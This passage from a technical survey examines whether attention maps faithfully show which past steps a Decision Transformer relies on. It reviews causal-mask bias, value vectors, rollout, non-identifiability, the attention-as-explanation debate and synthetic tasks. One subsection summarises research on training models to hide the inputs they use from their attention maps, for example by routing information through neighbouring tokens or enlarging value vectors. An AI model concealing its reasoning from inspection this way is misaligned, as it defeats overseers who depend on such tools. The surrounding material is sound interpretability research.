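The mask and the softmax matter most when a map seems to show that the model relies on early events. In *Conversational Topic Recommendation in Counseling and Psychotherapy*, Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf (2024) trained a DT to recommend the next topic in a counselling session. A state is an exchange between patient and therapist, an action is one of eight topics, and the reward estimates how well the two people are working together. The model has three layers with one head each and takes the last 20 exchanges as input.

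They summed the final layer's attention weights for each timestep and found that the model generally focused on earlier positions, whether counted from the start of the window or the start of the session. A context of 15 exchanges also usually gave better predictions than one of 20. From these two results, they suggested that some starting point in the context may be key to the model's recommendation.

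This is plausible, since people often explain at the beginning of a session why they came, but there are two other possible explanations. The first is the causal mask, which lets more timesteps attend to early positions than to late ones. Gunal and colleagues plot "normalized" scores without defining the normalisation. If they added up whole columns, a model that spread its attention evenly over the available timesteps would give the first of 20 timesteps 18 per cent of the total and the last one 0.25 per cent. If they used only the bottom row, the same model would give each timestep 5 per cent, and higher scores at early positions would mean that the model really does give them more weight.

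The other possible explanation is an attention sink, in which case the preference would be real but unrelated to what the patient said. The plot by position in the session can't rule this out. It leaves out padded windows, so the session's first exchange appears only in the first position of a window, and the second exchange only in the first two. Any preference for the start of the window would therefore also look like a preference for the start of the session.

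Two of the paper's results fit the informative reading poorly. The first is the plot by position in the window, which combines windows from the whole session. If sessions are much longer than 20 exchanges, the first position usually holds an exchange from the middle of the conversation, and there is no obvious reason why an exchange 19 turns back should matter more than the latest one. The second is the effect of shortening the context. This removes the oldest exchanges, which should hurt predictions if those exchanges were important, but on the overall reward the correlation between predicted and actual topics rose from 0.361 to 0.403. On one of the other reward scales, it fell from 0.375 to 0.348. These figures are averages of five runs with no error bars, so the differences may be noise.

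One could separate the explanations without retraining the model. Dividing the bottom row by its uniform share would remove the effect of the mask. Starting the window one exchange later would then show whether the bright column follows the exchange or stays at the left edge.

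## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

After someone corrects an attention map for the causal mask and rules out a sink, the map's bright cells show where a head places its weight. But the head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which the map doesn't show.

### The same output from opposite maps

Suppose a head in a hopper policy has value vectors that are long for states in which the foot is landing and close to zero for states in which the hopper is in the air. The foot is landing now, in $s_4$, and the hopper was in the air in the previous three states.

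Two models, A and B, differ only in this head. The vectors below are the values after the output projection, with returns-to-go and actions left out:

| State | Weight in A | Vector in A | Weight in B | Vector in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.03 | (0.01, 0) | 0.25 | (0.01, 0) |
| $s_2$ | 0.03 | (0, 0.01) | 0.25 | (0, 0.01) |
| $s_3$ | 0.04 | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.25 | (0.01, 0.01) |
| $s_4$ | 0.90 | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.25 | (3.6, 7.2) |

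A's map has a bright diagonal and B's is uniform, but their weighted sums are (0.901, 1.801) and (0.905, 1.805), so the rest of the network receives almost the same vector and picks almost the same action. Past steps contribute almost nothing to B's output, even though they hold three quarters of its attention weight.

One timestep later, the hopper is in the air again and the landing is a past state, but the landing's vector hasn't changed. B still gives it a weight of 0.25 and outputs about (0.90, 1.80), while A gives it 0.04 and outputs about (0.04, 0.08). The two policies now differ, and B's output does come from the past.

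This limits how far the example can justify discounting a scattered map. Every old state in a Decision Transformer (DT) was once the current state, and because of the causal mask, its vector is the same now as it was then. The match is exact in the first layer and close in later ones, where the only difference comes from the step that has dropped out of the window. A head therefore can't use its value vectors to ignore states merely because they are old. But it can permanently cancel a whole kind of token, such as past actions, because states, actions and returns-to-go (RTGs) each enter through their own linear layer.

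### Measuring the contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of the vector that the head actually adds up:

$$f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O, \qquad c_{ij} = \lVert w_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $b^V$ is a learned constant that some implementations include. In model B, the landing state has 25 per cent of the weight but over 99 per cent of the summed contributions.

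On 992 passages from Wikipedia, BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, gave very large weights to separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage. By this measure, those tokens contributed little, because the heads that gave them the most weight tended to give them short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators. BERT also gave shorter vectors to frequent words, although their weights were no smaller.

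For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and a typical vector was between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average length. Correcting a map for vector length would therefore change most cells modestly and a few special ones drastically. A DT has no separators, but the vectors of its three kinds of token could easily differ in length.

The direction of a token's contribution matters as well as its length. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), both contributions are long, but they sum to zero. A long contribution can also point in a direction that later layers don't use.

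Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether an input counts for or against the model's output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. Often it became more confident, so that input had been evidence against the answer. Across six language and image tasks, raw attention weights were among the worst of the methods they tested. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which shows whether increasing the weight would raise or lower the output, helped considerably. In a hopper policy, a large weight on the previous action could likewise mean either that the model repeats that torque or that it corrects for it.

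### What a position holds after the first layer

From the second layer on, an attention weight applies to a vector that already combines information from several inputs, so a column label such as "state 12" is only partly accurate.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT. For each position, they computed how sensitive its vector was to small changes in each input word, then expressed each sensitivity as a share of the total. After the first layer, the position's own word accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent. This fell to 14.4 per cent after layer 6 and 10.7 per cent after layer 12. In the last two layers, a different word contributed the most at 30 per cent of positions.

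A linear map fitted to the last layer's vectors could still identify 93 per cent of the original words. So the word labelling a column is usually still present in the vector, although most of what the vector contains is other information.

A DT has three layers and a causal mask, so these percentages don't carry over to it. Brunner and colleagues also found that nearby words contributed most on average in every layer they compared. Nothing in BERT's design favours neighbours and language is hardly Markovian, so local influence, like a local attention map, can occur in data that isn't Markovian.

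### Attention rollout

One remedy is to trace the weights back through all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this, called attention rollout. First, average the heads in each layer $l$ to get a single map $\bar{A}^{(l)}$. Then mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection, and multiply the results:

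$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Consider an example with two layers and three tokens, $s_1$, $a_1$ and $s_2$. In the first layer, $a_1$ gives a weight of 0.90 to $s_1$ and 0.10 to itself, while $s_2$ attends only to itself. In the second layer, $s_2$ gives 0.02 to $s_1$, 0.90 to $a_1$ and 0.08 to itself, so $s_1$ looks irrelevant in the final map. Rollout gives the three tokens shares of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.54. The share of $s_1$ is much larger than 0.02 because rollout also counts its route to $s_2$ through $a_1$.

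Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared these changes with the attention from the token used for the prediction. The rank correlations, averaged over 2,000 sentences, were:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
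|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Rollout clearly beats the raw weights in the upper layers, but the first layer's raw weights do about as well as the full rollout. On a larger pretrained model that classifies film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema found that neither agreed well with gradients. The final-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

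Rollout leaves out the value vectors, the output projection and the feed-forward networks. It also assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. In Makkuva and colleagues' small transformers, attention contributed almost nothing to the layer's output, but rollout would have credited it with half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

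Rollout also does not depend on which output one wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this for image classifiers, where the result is the same whichever class the model favours. For a hopper, rollout would give the same shares for all three torques, even if one torque depended on the last action and another on the current state.

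The causal mask adds another bias. Abnar and Zuidema tested models without a mask and warned that with one, rollout would favour early tokens unless it was corrected for the number of tokens each position can attend to. In a DT with 59 tokens and three layers of perfectly even attention, rollout gives the oldest token 6.1 per cent and the token just before the current state 0.66 per cent. The mask alone causes this roughly ninefold difference.

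*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on models that generate text and have a causal mask. On questions about short texts, rollout's average precision at finding the relevant passage was 23.1, against 73.7 for a method that suppresses the attention to each token and measures the effect. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two patches, which *AtMan* tentatively attributes to the mask. Abnar and Zuidema's warning would suggest artefacts at the opposite end. *AtMan* had to adapt rollout for this purpose, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout.

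### Different weights, identical output

In the landing example, the two heads had different value vectors. But even when the value vectors are fixed, the output may not determine the weights. Suppose a joint angle rises steadily over three successive states, from 1 to 2 to 3 degrees, and the projected values contain only this angle. All of the following rows give an output of 2:

| Weight on 1° | Weight on 2° | Weight on 3° |
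|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

(Softmax can approach the zeros but never reach them.)

Brunner and colleagues proved a general version. If the $n$ weights in a row change by small amounts $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the output stays the same when $\sum_j \delta_j f(x_j) = 0$, and the row still sums to 1 when $\sum_j \delta_j = 0$. When the value vectors have $d_v$ components, these conditions amount to at most $d_v + 1$ independent equations. With more than $d_v + 1$ tokens, there are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many other rows give the same output. Softmax weights are all positive, and small enough changes keep them positive. The weights are then "non-identifiable", meaning they can't be recovered from the head's output.

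For the simulated bodies, Chen and colleagues used one head with 128 components, and the current state attends to 59 tokens. This gives more equations than unknowns, so the argument doesn't guarantee that the attention weights can change without changing the head's output.

The first layer is an exception because its input has far fewer than 128 independent directions. A hopper window contains one RTG number, 11 state numbers and 3 torques per timestep, plus 20 timestep vectors, which makes 35 directions. The biases and layer normalisation add a handful of constant ones, for a total of about 40. The bottom row has 59 weights, so there are roughly 19 independent ways to change it without changing the output. For halfcheetah and walker2d, the total is just under 50 directions, which leaves about ten ways.

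The filled triangle in Kim and colleagues' attention map comes from this layer. If their DT had the standard size, infinitely many other bottom rows would have produced the same output. An evenly filled row leaves the most room for such alternatives. When one weight is close to 1, the others are already near 0 and can hardly fall, so little can change.

The Atari models have much more freedom, and not only in the first layer. Chen and colleagues divided the 128 components among eight heads, which leaves 16 for each:

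| Game | Context length | Tokens seen by the current state | Free directions per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, Qbert, Seaquest | 30 | 89 | at least 72 |
| Pong | 50 | 149 | at least 132 |

A good objection to this is that Brunner and colleagues allow any set of weights, but a head can only produce those that follow from its queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the key vectors therefore matters too.

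In a single-head DT, this restriction can remove the freedom completely. For the last token, the weights are proportional to $\exp(x_j \cdot u)$, where the vector $u$ combines the query with the key matrix. The weighted average of the tokens, $\sum_j w_j x_j$, is the gradient of the convex function $\log \sum_j \exp(x_j \cdot u)$, and two different rows of weights of this form can't have the same average. So if the value matrix and output projection together discard nothing, the output determines the weights.

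The freedom returns when the values leave out information that the keys contain. In the joint-angle example, the keys could distinguish a state by its timestep marker while the values contain only the angle. Determining whether this happens in a trained hopper policy requires testing the policy, because counting tokens and components isn't enough.

Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called what remains "effective attention". In BERT, this removed the large peak at the separator tokens in the middle layers. Effective weights can be negative, though, and can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative whose weights do sum to 1.

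### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing debated these issues in 2019, mostly using models unlike a DT. A typical model was a text classifier built on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a running state. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the LSTM's states, and researchers plotted the weights over the words.

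In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. To test the agreement, they ranked the words by attention and by gradient. On seven classification datasets, the average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. Attention agreed similarly weakly with the effect of deleting each word.

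They then kept the network's states fixed and shuffled the weights among the words. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words are decisive.

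Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier changed its answer. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. The largest weight usually mattered more than the random one, but in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the answer. They also removed weights one after another until the answer changed, which often took fewer removals when they ranked the weights by gradient rather than by size.

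#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace had tailored their alternative weights to one text at a time, and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

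"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all by giving every word the same weight. On one news dataset, this lowered the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there couldn't reveal much. On a set of diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word on its own. If the weights reflect something real about the words, this model should benefit from them:

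| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The trained LSTM's weights worked better than the simple model's own, which is evidence that the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. The last row comes from LSTMs that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones, and these weights mostly worked poorly.

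However, less extreme versions of those same LSTMs predicted about as well as the originals with substantially different attention. On the long reviews, one scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should make people hesitate to treat an attention map as the one true account of a model's decision. They distinguished a faithful explanation, which describes what the model does, from a plausible one, which only has to make sense to a reader. A test of which past steps a policy relies on needs a faithful explanation.

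They also measured how much the weights vary when the same design is trained from different random seeds. The weights varied considerably on the diabetes notes of patients without the disease. The same check would be useful for a DT, because if two training runs of one design produce maps that differ as much as the DT's and DDT's do, the difference between those two maps is weak evidence of a difference between the designs.

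#### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to keep their attention away from words they needed. They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} w_j\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of forbidden words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as those words receive more weight.

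Pruthi and colleagues trained an LSTM classifier to predict the gender of the person in a short biography, a label they had assigned from the pronouns alone. The classifier put 96.8 per cent of its attention on the pronouns and was always right. When training penalised attention to the pronouns, it put almost none on them and was still always right. A version given the biographies without pronouns was right only 63.3 per cent of the time, so the penalised model must have been using the pronouns.

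Reducing attention sometimes lowered accuracy. In a sentiment task with an irrelevant sentence added to each review, cutting attention to the review from 77.7 to 0.04 per cent lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 76.9 to 60.6 per cent.

Pruthi and colleagues also examined how models kept using words they were penalised for attending to. Recurrent networks passed the information to neighbouring words, which the penalty didn't cover. When the researchers blocked that route, models tended to enlarge the vectors for the penalised words, which offset the small weights. If a DT were penalised for attending to old timesteps, its attention map would become local, but it could still pass old information through recent tokens or enlarge the old tokens' value vectors. A more local map is therefore weak evidence that a design change has reduced the model's reliance on the past.

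#### How much carries over to a Decision Transformer

A DT has no recurrent network, so its first attention layer works on tokens that don't yet contain information from other tokens. When Jain and Wallace removed this kind of mixing by replacing the LSTM with a simple layer that treats each word separately, attention's correlations with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Serrano and Smith found that without such mixing before attention, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Abnar and Zuidema's first-layer correlation of 0.69 fits this pattern.

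This favours Kim and colleagues' choice of the first layer over an unspecified or averaged one. It doesn't show that their reading of the map is correct, because with a correlation of 0.7 across words, individual bright cells could still be unimportant. The first layer's map is also the easiest to label, but it is the furthest from the model's output.

### Recent evidence from language models

Studies from 2026 examine large transformers and also find that attention does not always match behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models that are told not to use a particular word and sometimes use it anyway. Attention to the instruction hardly differed between failures and successes, which suggests that it did not determine whether the model complied. Where the model had a strong tendency to produce the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 per cent of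 the attention in failures and 1.2 per cent in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.6 per cent in both.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of message inserted when a model's behaviour breaks down. The message that received the most attention had no effect on what the model did next, and the only one that worked received less attention. The attention comparison covers just 36 matched cases.

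Both studies average over heads, which can hide a head that matters, and the second uses a single layer. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against inferring behaviour from a summary map than against the idea that any particular head's weights matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test by disabling parts of the model.

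## What attention maps recover when the dependencies are known

In a synthetic task, the experimenter writes the rule that generates each token, so an attention map can be compared with known dependencies. The same check isn't possible for a trained hopper policy, because nobody knows in advance which past steps it relies on. Some transformers trained on synthetic tasks produce maps that match the rule almost perfectly, while others solve their task just as well with maps that are unrelated to it.

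### A causal graph in the first layer

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, fixed a graph that gives each position in a sequence at most one earlier position as its parent. For each sequence, they drew a new table of transition probabilities and used it to sample each symbol given the symbol at its parent position. If the parent is always the previous position, this produces an ordinary Markov chain. The last symbol is random, and the model has to predict the next one under the same table.

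The graph stays the same across sequences but the table changes, so the model has to estimate the table from each sequence. To do that, it must pair each symbol with its parent. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and no feed-forward networks. For a range of graphs, the first layer learned to attend from each symbol to its parent, so its attention map matched the graph.

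They also proved that training leads there in a simplified model. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, the trained weight on the parent satisfies

$$w_{i,\,p(i)} \ge 1 - O(1/T)$$

where $p(i)$ is the parent of token $i$. The proof rests on what the gradient measures at the start of training, when attention is still even. An earlier token's weight grows faster the more that token helps to predict the current one. In a chain, each step can only lose information, so no older ancestor is more informative than the parent, and the parent's weight grows fastest.

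A chain of zeros and ones shows how large the parent's lead is. Suppose half the sequences switch symbol with probability 0.1 at each step and the other half with probability 0.9. Nichani and colleagues' formula then gives the following initial push on the weight of each earlier token, with a second pair of probabilities for comparison:

| Steps back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
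| Switching probability 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Switching probability 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.89 |

The parent has the highest value in both rows, but only narrowly in the second, where a symbol almost determines its successor. Successive hopper states, only 0.008 seconds apart, also nearly determine one another. Even if the theorem applied to hopper, training might take a long time to separate the last state from the one before it.

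The theorem assumes that every symbol can follow every other, that the transition tables favour no symbol on average, and that the sequences are long. The first assumption fails for a hopper, which can't go from upright to lying down in one step. The theorem also covers a simplified model in which only two small matrices are trained, one after the other, on the exact expected loss. One of them compares positions in the first layer, so first-layer attention can't depend on the symbols. When Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments, the symbol-dependent part of the first layer still stayed small.

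When each token had two or three parents and the first layer had as many heads, each head learned one set of parents. No single head would show the whole graph, though an average over the heads would still show the right cells here. Nichani and colleagues have no proof that training finds this solution, because they would have to show what makes heads that start out alike specialise.

In Nichani and colleagues' task, the gradient on the first-layer rows of tokens without a parent is close to zero, so those rows stay as even as they were before training. An evenly filled row therefore means that none of the earlier tokens is informative about that token. Kim and colleagues interpreted the filled bottom row of the Decision Transformer's (DT's) hopper map differently, as a sign that the model treats the past 20 timesteps as equally important.

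#### From dependencies to causes

Time series researchers often want to recover such a graph from recordings, a problem called causal discovery. The first stage of training in Nichani and colleagues' proof works much like the Chow-Liu algorithm, a classical method that here links each variable to the earlier variable it shares the most information with. This finds the true parent because the tokens depend on each other only through the graph and the table they all share.

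The method fails when there is a hidden common cause. In hopper-medium-expert, the acting policy is such a cause, so old actions are informative about the current one even if no action directly affects another. An attention map could recover these statistical dependencies perfectly and still be wrong as a causal graph of the task.

### One dependency, two maps

In Nichani and colleagues' model, the first layer only pairs symbols with their parents, and the second layer makes the prediction. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies the same arrangement for ordinary Markov chains with two or three symbols and a new transition table for every sequence.

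To predict the next symbol in the sequence A B C A B A C A, the model has to use what usually follows an A. In the first layer, every token attends to the one before it and copies its symbol, so the B at position 2 also contains the information that it came after an A. In the second layer, the final A attends to the tokens that came after an A, which are at positions 2, 5 and 7. Each gets a weight of 1/3, and their symbols are B, B and C, so the model predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

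The first map shows a clean band next to the diagonal. The bottom row of the second map has bright cells one, three and six steps back, but their positions change with the sequence, so the row would look spread out if averaged over many sequences. Someone who saw only the second map might conclude that the model had missed the Markov property, but the model needs both layers to exploit it. The next symbol depends only on the symbol before it, but the evidence about the transition table is scattered over the whole sequence, much as the evidence about the acting policy is in a medium-replay trajectory.

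The maps match the circuit only at the end of training. Edelman and colleagues found that attention is spread evenly at first, and the model learns to predict from how often each symbol has appeared, ignoring the order. The loss then drops suddenly as the two layers line up. Before they do, the first layer starts to attend more to tokens an odd number of steps back, though only the previous one is useful. The zeros in the table above suggest why. A chain that switches with probability 0.1 and one that switches with probability 0.9 both produce the same symbol two steps apart 82 per cent of the time, so the two chains can't be told apart from such pairs, but they can from pairs three steps apart. A map from this stage of training would show a regular pattern that reflects the learning process more than the task.

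*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data. Models trained on D4RL are trained repeatedly on the same recordings, so they could learn a different solution.

### Chains with a longer memory

*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) studies chains of order $k$, where the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols. For order 1, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues averaged the first-layer attention map of a two-layer, single-head model over 100 sequences. Almost every token attended only to the symbol before it, and the weights hardly varied between sequences.

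For orders 2 and 3, they gave the first layer two and three heads respectively. In the simplest solution, one head attends one step back, another two steps back, and so on. They plotted each head's average attention from a single position and report "some variance" between sequences in some heads, but don't quantify it in the text. They attribute this variance to the weights still changing after the test loss had levelled off. That is plausible, but it also means that two models with practically the same loss can have different maps.

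The tidy solution isn't the only one. A standard transformer with two layers and one head per layer learned chains of order 4, and one with three layers learned order 8. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, without feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, a two-layer model with one head per layer can't match the last four symbols against earlier stretches of the sequence if its first-layer attention depends only on position, so the trained two-layer model must have used a different method.

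They constructed one possible way for a three-layer model, in which the first-layer weights work like the digits of a binary number. With $k=4$, the weights are:

| Steps back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Each of the four steps has twice the weight of the step after it, so every combination of four symbols produces a different sum. Layer normalisation then puts these sums on a common scale so that a later layer can check whether two of them match. The map would correctly mark the four steps that matter, but the oldest would have eight times the weight of the newest, although the rule depends equally on all four. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this solution exists but didn't show that training finds it. Their result is still a good reason not to read relative brightness as relative importance, even in a map that marks the right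 steps.

### A chain that leaves attention idle

All these models had to estimate a new transition table for each sequence. Makkuva and colleagues used the same table for every sequence, so their single-layer transformer could store it in its weights. As described earlier, the transformer then relied mainly on the residual connection, and attention added about 1 per cent to the layer's output.

They don't discuss the attention map, but another of their results largely determines what it looks like. The vectors that mark each token's position ended up practically identical, so a token was effectively just a 0 or a 1, and the comparison of a query with a key could depend only on the two symbols. Each row of the map can therefore contain only two different weights, one for zeros and one for ones. The current symbol gets the same weight as every earlier copy of it, even one from 900 steps ago.

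This model's attention map should therefore be a filled triangle with no diagonal band. Yet the model solves its task perfectly, and its predictions depend only on the current symbol. It is a counterexample to inferring misplaced reliance on the past from a scattered map, though it is much smaller than a DT.

The model correctly learned that the same rule holds everywhere in the sequence, and the constant position vectors reflect this. Nichani and colleagues' chain is also Markov, but it differs in whether the model needs attention to find out the rule. Hopper-medium is closer to the fixed table, since the simulator and the behaviour policy are the same in every trajectory.

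### Matched brackets

A task can also require information from the distant past and still barely constrain the attention map. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on bounded Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly matched brackets of several types, with a limit on nesting depth. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" isn't. To close a bracket correctly, the model must know the type of the last one still open, which can be many tokens back. One would expect the attention map to show a bright cell at that open bracket.

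Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Informally, such a model can predict optimally for strings of any length only if the contributions of every matched pair cancel out in the second layer. They can cancel whenever the ratio between the attention weights on an opening bracket and its closing bracket is the same for every attending token. The model can then predict optimally if it also has suitable value vectors and a large enough feed-forward network.

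The proof of the first half relies on inserting matched pairs of brackets into a string, which doesn't change which bracket is still open. If the two brackets in a pair didn't cancel exactly in the sum, enough pairs would outweigh the open bracket, and the model would get that bracket's type wrong.

Uniform attention satisfies the condition. Suppose a model has read "[()" and its value vector for "(" is the exact opposite of the one for ")". The two cancel at equal weights and only "[" remains, so the model can predict that the next closing bracket must be "]". The attention map doesn't show this cancellation, which depends on the value vectors. Wen, Liu and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these were over 99 per cent accurate.

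#### Forty runs of the same design

Training could still favour the intuitive map, so Wen, Liu and colleagues trained two-layer, single-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All were at least 97 per cent accurate, but most didn't attend to the last open bracket. To compare maps between runs, they added up the squared differences between corresponding cells. On one string of 16 brackets, the average difference over 40 random initialisations was 2.20 with position markers and 2.27 without. For completely random maps it would be 2.85. When they fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so a more constrained design makes the map more reproducible.

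With a slightly different architecture and longer strings, they compared the layers separately. Random maps differ by 3.33 here:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.05 | 7.7 | |
| Three layers | 0.07 | 5.1 | 24.1 |

The upper layers' attention maps differ more between runs than random maps do, because each row of a random map has fairly even weights, while trained heads can concentrate on different tokens in different runs. The first layer's maps are very consistent between runs, but in the three-layer models they were close to uniform, so they give little information about which past steps matter.

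Two models with the same design, trained on the same task, differed only in their random seed. On incomplete bracket strings, one attended more to the current position and the other more to the start of the string, but both were at least 97 per cent accurate. By the standard that critics apply to the DT on hopper, the first model's attention would count as local and the second's as badly scattered.

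#### Tidy maps that mean nothing

Wen, Liu and colleagues also found the reverse problem when they trained a four-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, so that each position outputs its own token. The model was over 96 per cent accurate, and several layers had neat attention patterns, such as attending only to closing brackets. These patterns don't help with copying, which the residual connections can do alone. In another run, some heads attended to the current position, which would solve the task, while others again attended to closing brackets. A reader who didn't know the task could not have picked out the relevant heads from the map.

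Measuring how far a model violates the balance condition requires both its attention weights and its value vectors. On complete strings about 16 times longer than those in training, models with smaller violations did better, and training models to reduce the violations improved their accuracy. On incomplete strings, the size of the violations no longer correlated with performance, but the extra training still helped.

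### Planning traces

In the Markov-chain tasks, a dependency usually spans a fixed distance, but in plans the distance can vary. For example, whether someone can walk through a door depends on the last action that opened or closed it, however long ago that was.

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on sequences of such actions. STRIPS is a formal language for planning problems in which each action has preconditions and makes certain facts true or false. The models saw only the actions and whether they were possible, never the facts. An action is possible if, for each precondition, the last earlier action that affected it made it true. (If no earlier action affected it, their definition also counts it as satisfied.)

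One of their designs builds this rule into the attention. It has one head per fact and replaces softmax with stick-breaking attention:

$$w_{ij} = S_{ij} \prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1} (1 - S_{ik}) \quad \text{for } j < i$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well action $j$ matches the query from action $i$. Suppose the sequence is: open the door, close the door, paint the wall, walk through. When the head for the door processes the last action, opening and closing the door each have a score of 1, and painting has 0. Closing the door gets a weight of 1, and opening it gets 0 because the later match contributes a factor of $1-1=0$. The map therefore identifies the action that makes walking through impossible. If no earlier action affects the door, the whole row is zero, which softmax doesn't allow, so the head needs no attention sink.

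Núñez-Molina and colleagues proved that with the right parameters this model classifies every sequence correctly. But the design that guarantees a readable map was harder to train and needed more data to generalise reliably. A more standard transformer, with stick-breaking attention but no link between heads and facts, reached near-perfect training accuracy and generalised well. That design doesn't force any particular head to track the door. Versions without stick-breaking attention didn't generalise to long sequences, but the planning rules extracted from one trained on shorter sequences did.

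### How a Decision Transformer compares

The maps match the true dependencies most closely when the model can't solve the task without attention and has few other means of processing the information. A standard DT on hopper meets few of these conditions:

| Conditions in the favourable experiments | Decision Transformer on hopper |
|---|---|
| The rule changes between sequences, so the model needs attention to infer it | The simulator never changes, and the behaviour policy changes only in mixed datasets |
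| First-layer attention depends almost entirely on position | Queries and keys can also depend on states, actions and returns-to-go |
| No feed-forward networks or layer normalisation | Has both |
| One first-layer head for each parent | One head per layer, although an action can depend on both the state and the return-to-go |

The Markov-chain circuit needs a second layer to use the first layer's output, but each extra layer also adds another route for the information. In the bracket experiments, the third layer was by far the least reproducible. If any map of a DT resembles the true dependencies, it is most likely the first layer's, provided that the model uses that layer for the task.

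Kim and colleagues' experiment with directly learned weights is closer to the favourable conditions than their original DT, because those weights depend only on position. Nichani and colleagues' theory makes it more credible that the resulting band reflects where the useful information is in the data, but it doesn't make the original DT's filled triangle easier to interpret.

Tasks that need memory, such as the T-maze, also come closer, because a single-layer model can't solve them without attention.

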